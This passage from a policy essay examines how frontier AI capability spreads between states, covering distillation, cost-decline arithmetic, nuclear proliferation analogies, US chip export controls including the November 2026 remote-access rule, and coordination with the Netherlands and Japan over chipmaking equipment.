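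The laboratories are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the reasoning their models produce before answering, and ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that early results show distillers collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through other countries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also helps less with programming, where the customer has to see the code and the steps the model takes. The gap should grow towards a year over the next few generations of Chinese models if IFP is right and the defences hold, but it should barely change if Beren is right.

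Smaller states can download a Chinese open-weight model and use it as the teacher for distillation. They don't need an account that a provider could close.

### How long a poorer state would take

Suppose the leader spends $1 billion to train a model and a smaller state can afford $10 million. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor f every year, the smaller state can afford to train an equally capable model once the cost has fallen a hundredfold. This takes ln(100)/ln(f) years.

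The table's last column shows how far the frontier would have moved by then if the length of tasks models can complete kept doubling every 4.2 months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimates.

| f | Years to reach today's frontier | Task length at the frontier by then, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 4,000 times |
| 6 | 2.6 | 160 times |
| 16 | 1.7 | 27 times |
| 60 | 1.1 | 9 times |

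Estimates of f differ this widely because researchers measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues put growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 3 a year, and Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch put it at about 6 in 2025. In a rough analysis that December, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute got about 16 and 60 by looking at how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones. Estimates like his can include the benefit of training on a better model's answers, which only a follower can get. That makes them suitable for this calculation, but they would fall if the leaders stopped publishing models and blocked distillation.

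If the follower's budget also grows by a factor g each year, the time falls to ln(100)/(ln f + ln g). A state that doubled its spending every year while costs fell threefold would need 2.6 years instead of 4.2. IFP's estimate that a sixteenfold disadvantage causes a 13-month delay implies a combined annual factor, f × g, of about 13.

The formula covers only the cost of training, and it applies only if the state can hire people who know how to train a model. A government that downloads an open-weight model need not wait until it can train its own. Its lag depends on how soon somebody publishes a comparable model, which has recently taken four to eight months.

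Whether it matters that a state gets a capability late depends on how the state uses it. A state that reaches today's frontier in 2.6 years could still use the model to repress its own citizens, but it would have little hope of overpowering a leading state that had kept advancing. Hacking falls somewhere in between, because the delay gives defenders time to use the better model to find and repair weaknesses, but many organisations are slow to do so.

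### Why Kennedy's forecast failed

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had untested bombs. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons.

| State | First test | Main outside help |
|---|---|---|
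| United States | 1945 | British research and scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Espionage at Los Alamos |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | Scientists back from the Manhattan Project |
| France | 1960 | Little |
| China | 1964 | Soviet experts and equipment, until 1960 |
| Israel | None acknowledged; bomb by about 1967 | A French reactor |
| India | 1974 | A Canadian reactor, supplied for peaceful use |
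| South Africa | None acknowledged; bomb by about 1980, later dismantled | Some foreign technology |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Stolen European centrifuge designs and Chinese help |
| North Korea | 2006 | A Soviet research reactor and Pakistani centrifuge technology |

This list includes espionage, returning scientists and supply by a patron. Even so, the second state got the bomb four years after the first, and the tenth got it 61 years after the first. Many richer countries could have built one in that time but did not.

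The main technical obstacle to building a bomb was the explosive material. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger quantity of highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant or an enrichment plant. After India's test, the main exporters agreed to restrict sales of this equipment. Advanced chips are the nearest counterpart in AI, since few companies can make them. But chips are sold by the million for ordinary business, and the number needed for a given capability falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen in the same way.

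American protection and pressure stopped several allies from building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on the United States to deter an attack, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. A powerful state could similarly offer allies access to its best AI models in return for not building their own, although the allies would have to trust it not to withdraw that access.

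Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections, in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. AI has no such treaty, and inspection would be harder. Inspectors can count fuel rods and find large data centres, but a data centre's appearance would not reveal whether it was training a military model or answering students' questions. A copied model would also fit on a drive small enough to hide in a drawer.

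States' own reluctance may have limited the spread of nuclear weapons as much as any of these. Sweden gave up its bomb programme in the 1960s because its government came to doubt that a bomb would make the country safer. Such reluctance is the limit that most clearly doesn't carry over to AI. Nuclear weapons are useful for almost nothing except threats and destruction, whereas every government has ordinary reasons to want better AI in its hospitals and tax offices. Nuclear history therefore gives some hope for controlling the ingredients, but much less for persuading states to do without the technology.

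### Which states are likely to follow

China is the only follower for which the evidence is strong. Several Chinese companies have models within a year of the American frontier by almost every measure. The leading models that Epoch scored in the first half of 2026 came from American and Chinese companies.

For other states, most of the evidence consists of plans and investments. France has Mistral AI, which trains its own models and publishes the weights of many of them. South Korea's government chose five teams in August 2025 to develop national models. The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and an agreement with Washington to build a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia has started a state-backed AI company, Humain. All of them are far behind in compute. In a 2025 survey of the world's AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, the United States had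 about three-quarters of the computing power identified, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had about a tenth.

If states could get the capability only by developing it themselves, those with the most compute would probably get it first, and the third might get it years after the second. Open-weight release changes this, because dozens of governments could start using a published model within days. For example, sanctions make it hard for Russian companies to buy the chips for a frontier training run, and Russian models have lagged well behind. But Russia needs far fewer chips to run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 against foreign computer networks, and both models are free to download.

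## Export controls on chips and what they have achieved

Advanced chips are the easiest input to frontier AI for another government to withhold, because making them takes a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI laboratories use. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and its most advanced lines need lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Writers on export controls call such a step a chokepoint, because so few firms can perform it that their governments can deny it to other countries.

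Export controls on chips do little at first, because a country that can't buy new chips keeps those it already has. The controls have more effect as those chips go out of date and everyone else moves to better hardware. This delay is one reason people still disagree about whether the controls work.

### How a control works

An export control is a legal requirement to hold a government licence before sending listed goods or technology to certain destinations or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. An exporter has to check what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

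The H100, a powerful Nvidia chip from 2022, is on the control list, but in June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was not enforcing any licence requirement for Singapore as a destination. A dealer sending H100s to a customer there still needed a licence if the customer's ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, a requirement that BIS (2026) had restated in guidance at the end of May. The dealer also needed one if the customer was on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy.

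BIS then applies a review policy, which often matters more than the licence requirement itself. It can presume denial, which in most cases amounts to a ban; presume approval, which mostly means paperwork; or decide case by case. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million per violation, and BIS can separately fine a company twice the value of the deal. American law also covers many chips made abroad with American software or equipment, so the controls reach chips from TSMC's factories.

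The rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP.

### Changing rules and redesigned chips

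The first sweeping controls, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. They covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia reduced the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

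The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap that October. It dropped the condition on data rates, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. It also added limits on processing power per square millimetre. For some chips the controls now began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. The H20's fast memory made it much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

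In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for 18 close partners and quotas for most other countries, and controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

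Policy on sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more memory than an H100 and the same TPP, nearly seven times the H20's 2,368. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. For sales to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

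### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still use them through remote access, by renting computing power in data centres abroad. Since October 2023 the rules had required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The rules did not expressly specify whether a Malaysian data centre that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese customer was buying them "for" that customer, and many companies assumed it was not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP) has estimated that remote access may supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, though any such figure is uncertain because most rental contracts are private.

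Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best-known case. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether the company had broken export controls, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Department of Justice now leads a criminal investigation. In November 2026, press reports about ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive drew wide attention to the case, and members of Congress asked why the Commerce Department had not blacklisted the company.

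No authority has publicly found that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the two departments' joint statement of 16 November announced no charges against the company. A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS did not state in the order that any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of the other six companies belongs to Alibaba, which says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips.

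The affair helps explain the timing of the new rule, but smuggling and rental are different problems. Smuggling chips into China was already against the rules, while rented chips stay in Malaysia, where an inspector would find none missing. Senator Maria Cantwell raised the rental problem in a letter on 15 November, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. She cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

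### The rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November. It took effect three days later, with comments open until 19 January 2027. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The law firm takes this as a sign that the government was divided over it.

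Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned. Restricted companies are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The National Law Review calculated how many chips it takes to cross the threshold:

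| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

DeepSeek reported that training V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 757 chips, the most the rule allows without a licence, the same work would take about five months. A company could therefore still train a model of that size slowly, but a current frontier model needs far more compute. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If about 20 H200s can hold Kimi K3, then 757 can hold 37 copies, which is plenty for a hacking campaign.

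A company can't avoid the threshold by splitting its work across connected sites, because the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers" that operate as a single pool. But the wording seems to allow a company to rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering customers' questions.

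A supplier must find out who its customer's customers are and who owns or controls them. If a data centre will not or cannot provide this information, the supplier is presumed under the rule to know of a violation unless it first resolves the doubt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also applies where a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips and uses them to train or supply models for a Chinese company. This closes an obvious loophole, but it requires the supplier to know how a company it does not deal with is using rented chips.

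Data centres that already provide restricted companies with this much compute have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, to get a licence. A centre that continues without one risks being unable to buy more chips. BIS will review applications case by case, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain what BIS will consider, or what happens to a centre that has applied but is still waiting for an answer when the 90 days end. BIS could therefore refuse nearly all applications or approve many of them under the same rule.

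The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Factories outside China now also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, unless the designer has been approved or meets set conditions. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei's Ascend chips, on orders from customers that concealed Huawei's role.

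Some compute remains outside the rule. A data centre needs no licence if it runs only "commercial recommender systems" for restricted companies, which choose the products or videos a user sees, and the supplier reports the arrangement. These systems use the same chips as language models, so BIS will depend on the data centre to report honestly what its chips are running. The National Law Review also notes that the rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, because they haven't been exported. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent chips in Virginia that it can no longer rent in Malaysia, though American authorities could monitor it more closely there.

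The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS previously advised that computing power is a service, outside its authority, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this power, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale concludes it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS also now maintains that the 2023 rule always required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it has invited companies that read the rule otherwise to report themselves.

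### How much compute China has

A survey of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about five times as much computing power as China. The survey relied on public information and covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have good reasons to keep theirs secret. IFP also estimates a sixteenfold gap between the two countries' leading laboratories, in favor of the United States. Neither figure shows how much of the difference the export controls caused.

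Figures for China's own chip production are more useful, because they show what the country could rely on without imports. Huawei is the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three-quarters of an H100's, but Huawei cannot make many. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some industry analysts put the figure several times higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of dies from TSMC.

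Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the National Security Council, estimated in a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. He based these figures on Huawei's published plans and on production estimates. The percentage falls even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's grows faster. McGuire has an interest in showing that the controls worked, and a production breakthrough at Huawei would make his forecast too low. But even if the true figures were three times his estimates, Huawei would produce only about 15 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2025 and 6 per cent in 2027.

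Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. In a 2025 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated from press reports and other public evidence that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Their central estimate of 140,000 is more than 180 times the number of H100s needed to cross the new rule's threshold.

Prosecutions confirm that chips are smuggled on a large scale, but they can't measure how much, because a rise in cases could reflect more smuggling or better policing. In their joint statement, the departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations, with allegations covering billions of dollars' worth of chips. In one case, made public in December 2025, prosecutors described a network that removed Nvidia's labels from H100s and H200s, relabelled them with the name of an invented company and shipped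 them as ordinary computer parts. A Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty before the case became public.

Legal sales have added very little to China's compute since 2025. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported in February 2026 that the US government had approved small amounts of the H200 for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. If China's government is turning away the best chip it can legally buy, then its own policy is limiting China's compute along with American law. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now to guarantee Huawei a market.

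Chinese AI developers still complain of a shortage of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In a December 2025 paper, DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world to having used less compute in training. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research while his team used most of its own to serve customers. A shortage of compute is also a convenient excuse for any laboratory that is behind, but Tencent told its investors something similar in November 2025, when it said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips.

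This evidence strongly suggests that the controls have had some effect. Chinese companies have fewer good chips than they want, and they pay smugglers and foreign companies that rent out chips to get more. How much this has delayed their models is a separate question.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

The fullest recent case for tightening export controls is Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028*, which describes two possible outcomes. In one, the United States and its allies act in time against smuggling, remote access and the distillation of American models, and democracies enter 2028 with a large and growing lead. In the other, they fail to act, Chinese companies catch up or nearly do, and the Chinese government gets frontier systems for its army and police at about the same time as its rivals.

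The argument is mainly about timing. A chip sold this year will train and run models for several years, so decisions in 2026 affect what China can do in 2028. If AI also speeds up AI research, compute would matter more in those years than it does now, because a laboratory could use its chips to run additional AI researchers. On this view, the United States would be foolish to give up its one clear advantage just as it becomes most valuable.

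The scenarios show what Anthropic thinks is at stake, but they are not evidence that controls work. China catches up in the second scenario because Anthropic assumes that access to chips and American models decides the race. Anthropic's commercial interest in chip controls is a reason for caution here too, but some of its critics also have commercial interests, including the most prominent one, a chip seller.

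### Whether controls help Chinese chipmakers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in May 2025 that the controls had failed. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to about 50 per cent in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the motive and government support to develop their own chips faster. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the Cairo Review essay, reached a similar conclusion without Nvidia's financial stake, pointing to DeepSeek's progress.

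Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, which were slower and came with worse software. American export controls now force them to, and their engineers are finding and fixing the faults. Chipmakers learn a great deal from demanding customers, and these two are among the most demanding in China.

Defenders of the controls usually argue that Beijing had decided to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and released its "Made in China 2025" plan, with targets for domestic production, in 2015. Controls on chips may encourage China to build its own factories, but controls on chipmaking equipment, including Dutch and Japanese machines, hold those factories back. McGuire's figures suggest that the equipment controls have so far had a much larger effect, because China has plenty of demand for its own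 chips but too few chips to meet it.

China's response to the H20 and H200 also weakens Nvidia's argument. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended selling the H20 in July 2025, arguing that Chinese developers would become dependent on American technology. Beijing evidently saw that dependence as a danger and discouraged the purchases. If China means to become self-sufficient whatever America sells it, then selling more chips will not stop Huawei and will only help Chinese laboratories in the meantime.

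### The cost in revenue and influence

Huang has estimated the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. He argues that losing it deprives Nvidia of money for research and lets Chinese hardware become the standard for developers in China and later in other countries. A company that has written its software for Ascend chips may not switch back to Nvidia.

The best independent evidence on cost comes from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2024, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies whose customers did not. The affected suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. They cut ties with Chinese customers and did not find enough new customers to replace them. The study covers export controls generally, and most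 of the companies in it were in a weaker position than Nvidia is now.

Demand elsewhere has made up for the AI chip sales lost in China. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, while China's share of it fell. TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so for much of that time Nvidia sold the chips it could not sell to Alibaba to Microsoft or Meta instead. This argument will be weaker if the AI boom ends and Nvidia has chips to spare.

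The argument about influence is harder to dismiss, because it concerns markets that take years to develop. Huawei has few chips to export now, so most countries that want advanced chips have to buy them from American companies. But under the new rule, companies in Malaysia and Brazil have to wait for a licence, and other governments may conclude that American supply is unreliable. The Trump administration made the same complaint about Biden's Diffusion Rule. The new rule is stricter in one respect. The Diffusion Rule let companies ship 26.9 million TPP a year to a customer without a licence, more than twice the new threshold for serving restricted companies, although the two limits apply to different things.

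### Retaliation over minerals

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which some chips contain. On 3 December 2024, a day after the US announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US.

A larger clash followed in the autumn of 2025. At the end of September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. On 9 October China announced that it would require export licences for rare earths and for foreign goods containing even small amounts of them, a measure similar in form to America's chip controls. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and each government suspended its measure for a year, in the case of the Affiliates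 Rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

This is the best of the three objections, because the retaliation has already changed American policy. HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that Washington had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. After the US confirmed the Megaspeed investigation, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls, and a spokesman promised necessary measures in response, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore's Megaspeed*.

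Supporters of the controls answer that China used minerals as leverage before there were AI chips to control, when it cut off rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands. They also argue that giving way teaches Beijing that the threat works, and that the proper remedy is opening mines and refineries elsewhere. They are probably right over ten years, but a refinery takes years to build, and the period Anthropic describes as decisive ends in 2028. Until then, the United States can tighten its chip controls only as far as it can tolerate a shortage of rare-earth magnets.

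### How to test what the controls have done

Judging what the export controls have achieved requires estimating how far behind Chinese models would have been without them. Both sides tend to cite China's current position as if it settled the matter, with critics pointing out that Chinese models are only months behind and supporters that they are still behind.

IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. If having a sixteenth of the compute puts Chinese laboratories 13 months behind, then each doubling of their compute would bring them about three months closer. The delay caused by the controls therefore depends on how much compute they would otherwise have had:

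| Chinese laboratories' compute without controls, compared with now | Delay caused by the controls |
|---|---|
| The same | None |
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months |
| 16 times, level with American laboratories | 13 months |

The last row almost certainly overstates the effect of the controls, because Chinese companies also spend less. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years, while Microsoft had said it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. Some of the difference is a result of the controls, as Tencent's experience suggests, since a company will not budget for chips it cannot buy. Given both facts, the middle rows seem more plausible. The calculation leaves out distillation, which has probably made up some of the lost time.

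The same method suggests that the new rule could set Chinese laboratories back by about another six weeks on average, if remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. A laboratory that rents half its compute would lose about three months. These modest delays assume that laboratories lose all their rented chips at once, that BIS refuses nearly every licence, and that companies find no substitute.

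A proper test would need data that nobody has published. Researchers would need to know how many chips each Chinese laboratory owned, rented or smuggled each year. They would also need a credible estimate of how many it would have bought without the controls, perhaps based on its budgets and orders before October 2022. They could then see whether laboratories that lost more compute fell further behind, using private tests that the developers had not trained for. To check the claim about Huawei, they would need to compare Chinese progress in products that the United States controls with progress in similar products that it does not. They would have to track both effects for years, because any benefit to Chinese chipmakers comes later than the damage to Chinese laboratories.

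The deadline of 17 February 2027 will provide a small version of this test. If BIS rejects most applications, companies that trained their models in Malaysia will lose compute, while companies with their own chips in China will keep theirs. If the first group's next models fall behind the second's, the controls are working roughly as intended. The comparison would be imperfect, because American laboratories are also making distillation harder and the companies that rented the most compute were already among the strongest. If BIS approves most applications, there will be almost nothing to compare.

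## Coordination among allied states

Every American control on AI chips depends on factories and machines in other countries. In *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, the writer Sebastian Mallaby calls complete independence "a crazy objective", since even the United States does not have it. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that no single democracy could build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Washington can deny China advanced chips only if several other governments help, so Premise 3 is partly a claim about alliances.

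### Chokepoints and their holders

A chip factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, prints a pattern on it, etches the pattern into the surface, deposits new material and inspects the result. It repeats this cycle dozens of times, using a different kind of machine for each step.

| Step | Main companies at the leading edge | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
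| Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Etching, deposition and inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Lithography is the printing step. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is about 0.3 in a good factory. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nanometres.

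A factory without EUV can still print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, slightly offset. This takes more machine time and introduces more errors, so each working chip costs more. Denying EUV therefore makes advanced chips expensive and scarce in China but does not stop China from making them. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip.

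High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Anthropic considers China's inability to make this memory at scale one of the main limits on Chinese AI chips. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of the memory to China, including memory made in South Korean factories.

### What one missing supplier did

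When one supplier's government stays out of export controls, its companies can keep selling after their foreign competitors have to stop, as happened with immersion lithography machines. On 7 October 2022 the United States required licences for tools going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and it barred Americans from helping those factories without permission. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA had to stop supplying them. The Netherlands had no equivalent rule for immersion machines until 1 September 2023, and ASML already held licences to deliver some of them until the end of that year.

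ASML's annual reports put its sales to China at about €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, a rise from 14 to 36 per cent of its revenue. Many of the orders predated the American rule, and most of the machines went to factories making older kinds of chip. But immersion machines can also make 7-nanometre chips through repeated exposures. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone whose 7-nanometre processor came from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which also makes Huawei's AI chips.

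SMIC had made a simpler 7-nanometre chip before October 2022, so the delay probably added more to China's capacity than to its know-how. Still, the machines will run for many years, and controls imposed after delivery can't get them back. In the meantime, American toolmakers lost business while China could still buy the most important tool.

### American law in other countries

Washington can try to compel a foreign supplier through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made abroad if they were made with American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was. In 2020 the United States applied the rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although neither company was American and the chips never passed through the United States.

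The United States mostly negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan. It reached a deal with the Dutch in January 2023, and in March their trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, described the new controls on ASML's more advanced immersion machines to parliament, as TechYes recounts. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. Neither government named China as the target. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes both countries' steps as significant but often discreet, because the two governments wanted to limit Chinese retaliation.

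The United States then went further on its own, claiming authority in October 2023 over exports of two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of both models from the US. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) quotes the next Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, saying "I'm making this decision for our safety", and reports that ASML expected no effect on its earnings.

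The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would reverse that. It would ban exports to China of all immersion machines, which the Dutch restrict only in part (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the procedure in the Senate version. Washington would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of 90 days. If talks failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment. In late November the bill's sponsors expected Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill.

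The same bill would require licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese factories, and the government would normally refuse them. Lithography machines need frequent adjustment and replacement parts, so a factory without the maker's help would stop more often and produce more faulty chips. Restricting servicing is the only control that affects machines China has already bought, including those from 2023. It would also give the factories a strong reason to learn to do the work themselves.

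### The Dutch government's objections

The Dutch government has formally rejected the US MATCH Act, citing Dutch sovereignty and the cost to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma took the complaint to Washington in June and told Bloomberg that it was "exceptional" for him to lobby Congress (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). In Beijing on 25 November, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said his government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass.

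Zhang reports that China provided 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and that the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Nvidia makes the same argument about chips, and both companies have sales to lose. The same reply applies here, because Beijing was funding domestic lithography long before the bill.

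Fear of retaliation is a better reason for caution. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of basic chips. The Netherlands is a small country, and it would face China's response to an American law.

The Dutch have widened their own export controls several times since 2023, and their disagreement with Washington is largely over who decides. That suggests a negotiated version of the bill could achieve much of what its sponsors want, though with more delay.

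### COCOM and Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work in Paris in January 1950. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc generally needed the approval of every other member.

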